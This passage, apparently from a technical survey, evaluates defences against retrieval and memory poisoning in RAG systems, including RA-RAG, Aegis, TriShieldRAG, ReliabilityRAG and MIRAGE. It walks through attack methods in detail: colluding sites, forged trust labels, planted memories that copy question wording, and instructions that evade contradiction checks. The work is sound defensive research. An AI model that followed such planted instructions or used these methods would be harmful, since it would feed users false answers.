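Suppose four sources have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. If the system used these as weights, the three poor sources would tie with the good one whenever they agreed on a different answer, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The rescaling gives weights of 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the good source outweighs the other three combined, 2.6 to 0.6. If there are $N$ possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right $1/N$ of the time and gets a weight of zero.

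The advantage of a good source over a poor one shrinks as $N$ grows. With four sources, the good one has 13 times the weight of a poor one, but with 1,000 sources and the same reliabilities, it has only about three times the weight. Hwang and colleagues note that $N$ can be capped when there are many sources.

To answer a user's question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant content, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took almost 15 hours on one graphics processor.

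### How RA-RAG performed

Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They used 200 questions from each to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. In the hardest test, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source had documents for about 60% of the questions.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with nine sources and the small model Llama3-8B. "Known reliability" means the system received each source's true reliability instead of estimating it. Robust RAG is an earlier defence that combines keywords from separate passages and assumes most passages are trustworthy.

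| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad | 5 bad | 7 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Known reliability | 74.5% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| Equal votes | 74.0% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Robust RAG | 67.6% | 45.7% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| No retrieval | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a version that used the sources' true trust scores. With seven bad sources, it also beat a version that gave every source an equal vote, on both TriviaQA (72.2% to 47.7%) and HotpotQA (55.7% to 38.2%).

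Voting worked even though seven of the nine sources usually gave wrong answers, because each bad source picked its wrong answer independently from nine that the researchers had created for the question. About four of the seven had documents on any given question, and their votes were usually split. The good sources agreed, so even two of them could win. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a worst-case test, but an attacker who controlled seven sites would have them all give the same answer.

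They also tried the method on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, checking their claims against Google News results. The method estimated their reliabilities at 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660. The figures were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 according to fact-checkers and the researchers' own checks. The estimates were close, but Google had already chosen which outlets to include, and its results may have contained the fact-checks themselves.

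### Colluding sources

Suppose an attacker runs three sites that look unrelated, and a fourth site is honest. The system asks ten checking questions. The attacker's sites answer nine correctly and give the same false answer to the tenth, while the honest site gets all ten right. The false answer wins the first vote on the tenth question by three to one, so the attacker's sites get a reliability of 1.0 and the honest site gets 0.9. Their new weights are 3 and 2.6. The false answer then wins the next vote by 9 to 2.6, and the weights stop changing, which leaves the honest site with the lowest score.

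More rounds of voting can't fix this, because the system never compares the answers with anything outside the group. An operator could include questions whose answers people have already checked, or start with higher weights for sources it has reason to trust. Dong and colleagues similarly used a database of known facts to set some sources' starting accuracy. This helps against sites that lie often, but the attacker's sites would fail a check only on the tenth question.

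Copied text or shared mistakes could reveal that sites have a common owner. But sites that publish only facts until the attack have no mistakes to compare, and a language model can easily reword the same claim for each site so that no text is copied.

An attacker may not need a second site. If only one source answers a checking question, its answer wins the vote automatically, and RA-RAG's formula counts the source as correct. The journalist's hot-dog page could have received a perfect score this way if no other page covered the subject. Ignoring questions that only one source answers would close this gap, but it would leave few questions for scoring specialist sources. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult because few sources cover them.

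### Sources that turn bad

A score is based on a source's track record, so an attacker can behave well until the system trusts the source and then lie. RA-RAG calculates its weights before it answers users and keeps them until the next update. Hwang and colleagues recognise that somebody could hack a reliable account between updates and publish a large amount of false information.

Human ratings can be slow to change too. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard's scores rarely changed, with an average of about two years between changes. This stability helps researchers compare sites over time, but it also gives an attacker time to exploit a site's good score.

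One lie may barely change a source's score, even after raters find it. Under Media Bias/Fact Check's formula, a single failed fact check adds 0.4 points, which would move an otherwise perfect outlet from "Very High" to "High". NewsGuard's criterion on false content covers a pattern of misleading readers, not a single false article. These rules suit newspapers that make honest mistakes, but an attacker may need only one false article to change the answer to one question.

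Updating the scores more often would give an attacker less time, but it couldn't prevent the first lie, because nothing in the source's record would predict it.

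## How should trust be combined with relevance in ranking?

A ranking rule has to weigh trust against relevance, because even a document with an accurate, high trust score may have nothing to do with the question. But attackers can raise the relevance of their own text.

Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, and the retriever finds the official policy and a stranger's email that copies the wording of the question. The policy has a similarity $s$ of 0.50 and a trust score $t$ of 0.95. The email has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.40.

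| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Rank by $s \times t$ | Policy first, 0.475 to 0.320 |
| Add | Rank by $w_s s + w_t t$ | Depends on the weights |
| Minimum | Drop documents with $t$ below $\theta$, then rank by $s$ | Policy only, if $\theta$ is 0.7 |
| Cap | Rank by $s$, but give documents with low $t$ at most $m$ of the $k$ places | Both kept, but further emails may be left out |

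Adding the two scores with weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust ranks the email above the policy, 0.540 to 0.443. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 ranks the policy first, 0.558 to 0.500.

### Multiplying similarity by trust

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache tested multiplication in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built a collection of 120 health documents and gave each type of source a fixed trust score, which they call a prior:

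| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers chose these numbers by judgement rather than from data. One odd result is that attackers do better if they leave the source blank than if they admit an AI wrote the text.

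Ten of the documents made false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the test questions. Each was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied each similarity score by the prior and kept the five highest-scoring documents.

Precision at five, the share of those five documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the share that were planted fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number of planted documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose from one to two for the other two. At least one planted document was still retrieved for every question.

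Koganti and Garrido-Lestache suggest that planted documents can rise in the ranking when the new scores push down clean documents with low priors. For example, a planted user-generated post with a similarity of 0.75 gets a new score of 0.30, which places it above a harmless AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.85 and a new score of 0.255.

Relevant documents gained 12 places in all, and planted documents lost only two. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing clean documents that weren't relevant, probably because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from source types with high priors. Another collection might show a smaller gain, and ten questions are too few to be confident about either result.

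The rule is stricter than it looks. To outrank a trusted document with similarity $s_T$, an untrusted one needs a similarity of more than

$$s_U = s_T \times \frac{t_T}{t_U}$$

With priors of 0.95 for trusted documents and 0.40 for untrusted ones, an untrusted document must have more than 2.375 times the similarity score of a trusted one to outrank it. If the trusted document scores 0.40, the untrusted one must score above 0.95, which is close to a perfect match. If the trusted document scores above about 0.42, the untrusted one cannot outrank it, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

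If the best trusted document scores only 0.10, an untrusted one needs just 0.24. Operators would usually want this, since it lets in less trusted sources when the trusted ones have nothing relevant. But this behaviour depends on the embedding model. If a model gives even loosely related texts a similarity of 0.5, five such texts from trusted sources would keep out every user-generated document.

An optional step in the study could make the defence weaker. It raises each document's prior according to the trust of its three nearest neighbours:

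$$t' = t + 0.10 \sum_{n} \mathrm{Sim}(d, n)\, t_n$$

If an AI-generated page closely imitates three peer-reviewed papers, with a similarity of 0.8 to each, its prior rises from 0.30 to 0.53. A peer-reviewed paper's prior can rise only from 0.95 to the maximum of 1. The step made little difference in this small collection, but attackers can exploit it to raise a page's prior by imitating trusted documents.

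### Adding trust to similarity

If trust and similarity scores are added together, a document can make up for low trust with a fixed amount of extra similarity. Arulnidhi Karunanidhi measured this effect in *Utility Under Attack*, using Aegis, an open-source memory for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. As described earlier, Aegis's screening let through all 360 false statements, so any protection had to come from the ranking.

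The experiment used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well assistants remember long chat histories. Each history had about 250 exchanges, and Aegis stored each exchange as a memory. For every question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave a plausible wrong answer and reused the question's wording. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted memories gave the number as 15. The model wrote these exchanges in one attempt, without testing them against the retriever.

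Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from them. False memories made up only 1.2% of the corpus, but they cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted memory ranked first for every question.

Aegis should have resisted this because its ranking formula includes a trust term. It gives memories from the user's own conversations a trust score of 0.7 and those from untrusted channels a score of 0. If the formula's smaller terms are equal, an untrusted memory ($U$) outranks an internal one ($I$) when

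$$w_s s_U + w_t t_U > w_s s_I + w_t t_I$$

Rearranging gives the lead in similarity that it needs:

$$s_U - s_I > \frac{w_t\,(t_I - t_U)}{w_s}$$

Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted memories were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence was, simply because they reused the question's wording. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544.

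| Setting | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved memories | Planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust weighting off | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped setting did no better than chance would explain ($p = 0.80$). The corrected one recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

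Under the corrected weights, planted memories still filled 8.8% of the 15 places, or about 1.3 per question. Karunanidhi describes these weights as a hard exclusion filter, because an untrusted memory would need a similarity above 1 to outrank an internal one at 0.5. The planted memories probably got through because a memory only has to outrank the fifteenth-best internal one to reach the model, and that one may match the question badly.

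Other systems use the same kind of formula with very different margins. *RAVE* (2025), which detects checkable claims, gives relevance a weight of 0.6 and credibility 0.4, and scores domains from 0.4 to 1.0. A snippet from the worst domain therefore needs a relevance score 0.40 higher than one from the best to rank equally. The developers tried relevance weights from 0.3 to 0.8, which give margins from 1.4 (a complete ban) down to 0.15. They chose 0.6 for its accuracy on ordinary data, with no attacker, so it's partly luck that the margin exceeds 0.32.

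*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)s$, where $t$ is the trust score and $s$ is a normalised similarity. If both scores run from 0 to 1, even an equal split ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives trust a lot of influence. The margin is then 1, so a fully trusted but irrelevant document would tie with an untrusted perfect match.

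A margin too small to stop a targeted attack may still prevent accidental damage. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of newly added documents, found that planted text reached 75–100% of the questions it was written for, 12–38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated ones. For the median question on the same topic, the best planted text missed the top five by only 0.037–0.061. With scores this close, even a weak trust term could change which documents reach the top five.

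### Honest evidence with a low label

In the first experiment, every untrusted memory was false and every internal one was genuine, so any penalty on untrusted memories looked like a good defence. Karunanidhi built two more corpora so that a memory's label no longer always matched whether it was true.

In Corpus M, 1.2% of the memories were planted and another 18.7% were harmless exchanges labelled untrusted. None of the harmless exchanges contained an answer. The corrected weights raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000, which shows that the defence can work even when most untrusted text is honest. But discarding the untrusted memories also removed a lot of irrelevant text, so Karunanidhi treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

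Corpus N had no planted memories, but the exchanges containing the answers had the untrusted label. Accuracy was 0.8583 with trust weighting off and 0.0417 with the corrected weights, when none of the memories containing the answers reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, which is at least safer than giving a wrong answer.

The corrected weights therefore excluded all the honest evidence in Corpus N, but let through over two-fifths of the planted memories in the first experiment. The planted memories copied the question's wording, while the honest ones were not written to match it. An attacker could also get true information excluded, without planting anything false, by making it arrive through an untrusted channel. An administrator who labels a good source too cautiously would accidentally have the same effect.

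Few real systems would have all their evidence labelled untrusted. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss grows in proportion to the share of evidence that is untrusted, so a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted documents would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

### Is addition the wrong rule?

Karunanidhi concludes that adding trust to similarity has no usable setting, because a trust weight high enough to stop the attacker also excludes legitimate text from untrusted sources. But the study tried only two settings. A trust weight of 0.25 and a similarity weight of 0.50 would give a margin of 0.35, just above the 0.32 the attacker gained, and nobody has measured how much legitimate text from untrusted sources this setting would keep. Even then, an attacker who tested different wordings could probably gain more than 0.32.

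Adding a trust score to a relevance score is better supported when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) reorders social media feeds to raise the credibility of what users see. Suppose each post has a known value $v$ and credibility $c$, and both count in proportion to the chance that the user sees the post. Sorting by $v + \alpha c$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on credibility, then gives a Pareto optimal trade-off, meaning that neither overall value nor overall credibility can improve without the other getting worse.

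Often the original scores are hidden, as when a search engine returns an ordered list without saying how close the results were. For this case, Bayiz and colleagues choose the new order $\sigma$ that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i |i - \sigma(i)| - \sum_p q_p\, c_{\sigma(p)}$$

The first sum measures how far the posts move from their original places. The second is the total credibility the user can expect to see, where $q_p$ is the chance that the user reads as far as position $p$. The researchers tested this on 500 simulated feeds for each year from 2021 to 2024, each containing 50 posts from X originally ranked by likes. The results were at most 7% worse than the optimum with known scores, and less than 4% worse for users who read about five posts.

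A web-search agent that reads the top five results could use the same method, so an operator could weigh credibility even when the scores are hidden. But the people who wrote the posts weren't responding to the new ranking, and the number of likes was fixed. In corpus poisoning, the attacker chooses wording that raises $v$, so the trade-off that works best on average may still be easy to exploit for a single question.

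Multiplying relevance by trust differs most from adding the two when trusted documents match the query poorly. The table shows how similar to the query an untrusted document must be to outrank a trusted one, using the health study's priors of 0.95 and 0.40 and the two Aegis settings.

| Trusted document's similarity | Multiply | Add, shipped weights | Add, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
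| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | Impossible | 0.68 | Impossible |

Multiplication is as strict as the corrected Aegis weights at 0.40 but far less strict at 0.10, so it would have given the honest evidence in Corpus N a better chance whenever the internal memories were barely relevant to the question. That makes it the better choice for an operator who wants to fall back on weaker sources, although nobody has tested the two rules on the same corpus.

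Neither rule can separate a legitimate document from a planted one with the same trust score. Both get the same penalty or bonus, so the one with the higher similarity ranks first, and that will usually be the one the attacker wrote to match the question. Any setting that admits a legitimate untrusted document therefore also admits a planted one that has the same trust score and matches better.

### Minimum scores and forged labels

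A minimum trust score excludes any document whose source falls below it, however similar the document is to the query. Alwasiak and colleagues set the minimum at 0.7, so a source scoring 0.69 is excluded even if it answers the question well, while one scoring 0.71 is ranked on equal terms with Reuters, which scores 1.00.

The strictest minimum trust requirement accepts only documents on a list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a filter on construction regulations, dropping any document whose hash wasn't registered. The filter was the most effective defence in the study and stopped every attack that relied on retrieved chunks.

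Some attacks still succeeded because LightRAG also builds a graph of the things its documents mention and writes a description of each. The filter didn't check these descriptions, so false statements from unregistered documents could reach the model through them. The wording of a genuine but unregistered amendment to the rules also reached the model this way, in 14 of 16 cases. The filter cannot distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, so checking the descriptions would have blocked both, even though people who consult regulations especially need the amendments.

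*TriShieldRAG*, by Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, combines a minimum with addition. It drops any document whose total score is below 0.35, and calculates the total as

$$T = 0.45\,p + 0.35\,c + 0.20\,s$$

Here $p$ is 1.0 for sources on an approved list, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for documents tagged as poisoned. Consistency, $c$, measures how many words a document shares with the others retrieved, and $s$ is the retriever's relevance score. A document labelled trusted scores at least 0.45, even if it is irrelevant and shares no words with the others, so it never falls below the cut-off.

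An attacker who forges the label gets the same guarantee. The forged document would also outrank a legitimate page from an unlisted site with a consistency of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.5, because that page scores only 0.43. Under the multiplicative rule, changing a label from user-generated to peer-reviewed multiplies a document's score by 2.4. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache confirmed that planted documents with forged labels were harder to keep out.

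TriShieldRAG's formula doesn't guarantee that a distrusted document will be dropped. A document tagged as poisoned starts with a score of 0.045 but can reach 0.595 if it is relevant and consistent with the other documents. Planted passages about the same false claim share many words, so they raise one another's consistency scores.

Mohanty and colleagues found that this can give planted passages higher consistency scores than clean ones. This began to happen when planted passages made up about 21% of those retrieved on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on a collection of web pages. The team had expected 50% for all three.

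The full system also screens documents for signs of poisoning before this step and puts the question to three language models afterwards. Against the original PoisonedRAG passages, it cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from the start of each passage and gave the passage an ordinary title. The screen missed all 500 passages, and attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without a defence. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 85% of the time with the system and 86% without it.

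The defence made things worse on Natural Questions because the formula ranked planted passages above clean ones, and the next step compounded the error. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the lowest-ranked third of the documents and asked the models again, which removed clean evidence and left them with mostly planted text.

All this happened even though the planted passages in the test had the source tag "POISONED". Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this tag was unrealistic, since a system that could correctly tag an attacker's documents would already have solved the problem. With an ordinary or forged label, the planted passages would have ranked even higher.

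### Capping untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes capping how many places in the retrieved results untrusted documents can take, while reserving some for them. The cap would stop a planted document that closely matches the query from pushing out all the trusted ones, and the reserved places would keep trusted documents from filling the results. Karunanidhi didn't build this, and TriShieldRAG lists a source-diversity quota only as future work. None of the later studies described here has tested such a cap against an attacker.

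The closest working system has a different purpose. Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026), in *W-RAG*, help companies draft documents from four collections: corporate records, scientific papers, regulations, and market reports and news. Each collection $j$ gets a share of the space in the prompt,

$$T_j = \frac{w_j}{100}\, T_{\text{total}}$$

and the system fills that share with the collection's best chunks. A close match in the news collection can't take space from the regulations. Dhulipala and colleagues report that drafts covered more of what they needed to than with ordinary retrieval.

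But W-RAG sets the shares mainly by how well each collection's topics match the request, so an attacker could enlarge the news collection's share by adding articles on the right topic. A version designed for security would need fixed shares, such as 80% for official documents and 20% for everything else.

Even 20% may be too much. In Karunanidhi's first experiment, the planted memories took exactly three of the 15 places, so a 20% cap would have let in the whole attack, which cut accuracy to 0.300. Mohanty and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded with a set number of planted passages among the five retrieved:

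| Planted passages out of five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 99% |

These figures include the effects of TriShieldRAG's ranking and voting, so they don't measure a cap by itself, but they suggest that admitting one untrusted passage is much safer than admitting two. One planted passage in five also seems to have done far less harm than three in 15, though both are 20% of the context. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures. A likely reason for the difference is that most of Karunanidhi's other 12 memories didn't answer the question, which left three planted answers against perhaps one or two genuine ones. The ratio of planted to correct passages probably matters more than the planted passages' share of the whole context.

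An operator could therefore set the cap relative to the number of trusted passages that address the question. But when no trusted passage does, that rule would admit no untrusted text, even though this is when the assistant needs it most. Retrieving more trusted passages to dilute the planted ones can also reduce accuracy. On LongMemEval questions that required combining several conversations, accuracy fell from 0.742 with 15 memories to 0.613 with 50, even without an attack.

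Karunanidhi's argument that a quota can't exclude all genuine evidence holds for Corpus N, which had no planted memories. But if the quota is three and an attacker adds three memories that match the question better than the honest untrusted ones, the planted memories fill the quota. Limiting each source to one passage would help against an attacker with a single account or website, but not against one with three.

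A system can also limit how much untrusted text counts instead of how much space it takes. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, each statement's reliability is

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

so confident wording can lower a statement's reliability but never raise it above the limit for its channel. With that limit at 0.2, as many as 50 false statements failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones in any of 400 trials. A version that judged reliability from the text gave way every time. The result depends on the attacker being stuck in a low-trust channel, and on the system already holding trusted statements about the subject.

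*MIRAGE* (2026) limits the influence of trust instead. It scores each claim mainly by how many independent sources support it, using $\log(1+n)$ for $n$ supporters. Moving from the least to the most trusted domain adds at most 0.35. The first supporter adds 0.69 and the second adds 0.41, so each adds more than trust can. This protects a true claim that appears only on obscure sites, but an attacker with two sites that look unrelated could outweigh a government page.

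No experiment here includes both honest evidence and planted falsehoods in the same untrusted channel. Corpus M had planted memories but no untrusted evidence, and Corpus N had the reverse. A test of a cap would need both, because they compete for the same places. It needn't be expensive, since Karunanidhi's four runs on the two corpora cost $11.22 in model use.

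## How can source trust shape the answer after retrieval?

Retrieved documents may still disagree, however the system ranks them. Suppose the assistant retrieves the official policy, which gives twelve weeks of parental leave, and two emails that give ten. The system can use source trust to choose among them and show the model only the documents it selects, or it can show the model all three and tell it how far to rely on each.

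### Keeping the largest group that agrees

RA-RAG's weighted vote, described earlier, chooses between answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, choose between documents, using their order in the search results as a measure of trust:

1. The model answers the question once per document, seeing only that document. The system drops any document that leads to "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
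3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers probably contradict (above 0.5).
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If sets tie, it compares their ranks in order and takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model answers again from the documents in that set.

The paper's example has five documents, two of them planted. The answers in this table are invented, but they lead to the same result.

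| Rank | Answer from this document alone | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve weeks | 4 |
| 2 | Twelve weeks | 4 |
| 3 | Twelve weeks for all staff | 4 and 5 |
| 4 (planted) | Ten weeks | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 (planted) | Twelve weeks, or ten for new staff | 3 |

Two sets of three documents have no contradictions: {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system picks {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks higher than document 5. If document 5, which was planted, had swapped places with document 3, the same rule would have kept it.

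Rank only breaks ties, so the system always keeps the largest consistent set of documents. If the official policy ranks first and two planted emails that contradict it rank lower, the system keeps the emails and discards the policy. It would also discard a legitimate correction that contradicts several old pages. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing the set with the highest total trust, but they didn't test this. With trust scores of 0.95 for the policy and 0.40 for each email, the system would keep the policy over two emails (0.95 to 0.80) but not over three (0.95 to 1.20).

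### What the guarantee requires

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted document entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The attacker must control at most a fifth of the documents, and the contradiction test must be accurate enough. If $m$ is the number of honest documents, the error rates must satisfy

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

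Here $\epsilon_1$ is the chance of wrongly flagging a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ is the chance of missing a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. The constant $\mu$ lies between 0 and ½, $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718.

With 20 documents, four of them planted, and $\mu$ at ¼, the test can miss up to about 25% of real contradictions but must raise false alarms for fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. The second limit is strict, given that the study's contradiction model misclassifies about 9% of ordinary sentence pairs, though not all of those errors are false alarms. The method may work despite more errors than the proof allows, since in simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, planted documents rarely got through until they made up about 30% of the total.

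The proof and the simulations assume that the test's errors are independent. This is doubtful under attack because honest answers resemble one another, so wording that hides a contradiction with one will probably hide contradictions with the others.

The one-fifth limit also applies only to documents that address the question. In the Google results the team collected, only 19–31% of documents, depending on the dataset, contained the correct answer. That is two or three out of ten, so an attacker with three pages could match or outnumber them.

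### Results with and without an attack

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with ten documents per question. Under attack, one document contained either a false statement or an instruction to give a false answer.

| Method | No attack | False statement, rank 1 | False statement, rank 10 | Instruction, rank 1 | Instruction, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
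| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Robust RAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack, whereas the older Robust RAG lost six points. Instructions did far more damage than false statements to the undefended system, but this varied by dataset. On 100 questions about recent news, a false statement ranked first cut ordinary RAG's accuracy from 77% to 45%, but ReliabilityRAG's only from 76% to 70%.

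The method was also more accurate than Robust RAG when several documents were planted. With the small model Mistral-7B and planted instructions in four of ten documents, it answered about 52% of the news questions correctly, compared with 26% for Robust RAG. But for this test the researchers had replaced every irrelevant document with a reworded copy of a relevant one, so more documents supported the correct answer than normally would.

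Checking every possible set of documents takes too long for lists of much more than 20, so the system instead draws 20 random pairs, gets an answer from each pair and looks for contradictions between the answers. Its chance of drawing the document at rank $i$ is proportional to $0.9^{i-1}$, so the first result is about 175 times as likely to appear in a draw as the fiftieth. With one planted instruction among 50 documents, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the document containing it ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

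Shen and colleagues also tried to evade the contradiction test. Their planted page contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was right and B was wrong, because the test rarely treats this as contradicting "A". When ranked first, the page entered the final set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A when it was also given the honest documents.

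### Are high ranks hard to poison?

Using rank as a measure of trust assumes that attackers find the top places hardest to reach. Shen and colleagues point out that search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. But they chose the ranks of the planted documents themselves, so their experiments don't test the assumption.

They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, because the search snippets often cut off the useful part. The ranks in their tests therefore reflected how closely a text matched the question, and an attacker can directly improve that match. In the study of assistant memories described earlier, a planted memory ranked first for every question when the system ignored trust.

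Google's ranking should be harder to manipulate, but an attacker can comment on a page that already ranks well or pick a subject that few pages cover. The assumption is therefore reasonable for some web searches but poor for a company's vector search, where similarity alone may decide the order.

For company documents, Shen and colleagues suggest basing trust scores on the author's seniority, how often people open the document and when it was last updated. An insider could manipulate the last two. Scoring by seniority would have favoured the new report into which the honest manager copied a false sales figure.

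### Counting supporters

*MIRAGE* chooses between sentences, so it can keep the good parts of a document and drop the rest. It splits 20 retrieved passages into sentences, which it treats as claims, and uses a contradiction model to find which claims in different passages support or contradict each other. Each claim $c$ then gets a score:

$$s(c) = \log(1 + n(c)) + 0.5\,\mathrm{trust}(c) + 0.3\,r(c)$$

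Here $n$ is the number of supporting claims, trust is a score for the domain and $r$ is the retrieval score, scaled so that the best passage gets 1. Support between claims in the set also raises the total score, and contradictions lower it. The system removes claims one at a time as long as each removal improves the total. If the remaining claims come from at least two domains and no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions, the model writes its answer from those claims. Otherwise it answers without any retrieved text.

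A claim's first supporter adds more to its score than any difference in domain trust can, so an attacker can gain by publishing the same falsehood several times. Three planted claims that support one another, all on forums with the lowest trust (0.20), would each score at least 1.20, while a government page with no supporters would score at most 0.70, even if it were the best match for the question.

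The attacker may not need three sites. The formula counts supporting claims from other passages, even if those passages come from the same domain. The final check requires only two domains, and legitimate pages may supply one of them.

The trust scores are also crude. Simple rules based on the web address give 0.90 to Wikipedia and other addresses containing "wiki", 0.80 to .gov and .edu sites, 0.65 to .org sites and 0.50 to .com sites. Britannica.com therefore scores lower than a .org domain newly registered by someone unknown.

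To test the system, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini make small factual changes to real passages. The table shows GPT-5-mini's factual accuracy scores out of 100, averaged over four sets of questions that need long answers. Without retrieval, it scored 70.3.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half altered | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All altered | 37.7 | 73.7 |

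The result for half-altered passages is impressive, but the model altered each passage separately, so the falsehoods were unlikely to agree with each other. RA-RAG's tests had the same weakness. MIRAGE acknowledges that its system might rate a coordinated falsehood as trustworthy.

When all the passages were altered, the system blocked retrieval for every question, so the gain came from ignoring the documents. This works for questions that a model can answer from memory, but an employee asking about a company's leave policy would get either no answer or a guess.

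It also isn't clear that the system blocked those passages because they were false. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the two-domain rule lowered the score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction rule lowered it only to 74.2. The instructions for altering passages banned web addresses. If the altered passages lost their original addresses, the system would have assigned them all to one "unknown" domain and blocked them for that reason alone.

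### Telling the model what to trust

The simplest way to tell a model how much to trust a document is to write it in the prompt. In 2024, this didn't work reliably. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) labelled each document high, medium or low credibility based on its relevance, age and source. Each document got the lowest level that any of the three allowed, so a relevant and recent page from a bad source still got a low label.

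One test used four-option questions about the news, with three fake articles for every real one. Adding labels raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 20.4% to 22.7%, still no better than guessing, and Mistral-7B's from 20.4% to 31.5%.

The researchers then trained models on examples that explained how to use the labels to reach the right answer. This "credibility-aware generation" raised Mistral-7B's score to 61.3%. That is a large improvement, but the model still got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though the source ratings in this test correctly separated the real articles from the fakes.

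The trained 7B model scored much higher when the labels were accurate. On one set of questions that required combining several documents, it scored 34.0% with labels based on a retriever's relevance scores and 62.6% with perfect labels.

Pan and colleagues argue for labelling doubtful documents instead of discarding them, because discarding would also remove useful documents that had been wrongly labelled. Their evidence is mixed for models without special training. With ChatGPT, discarding worked better than labelling on questions where old articles competed with new ones (76.9% to 67.3%), but worse on the fake-news questions (29.1% to 40.8%).

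Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, avoided retraining by changing how much the model draws on each document as it writes. A language model uses attention weights to decide how much information to take from each earlier word, and it calculates many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads. CrAM uses 100 sample questions to find the heads that contribute most to false answers. In those heads, it multiplies the weights on document $i$ by

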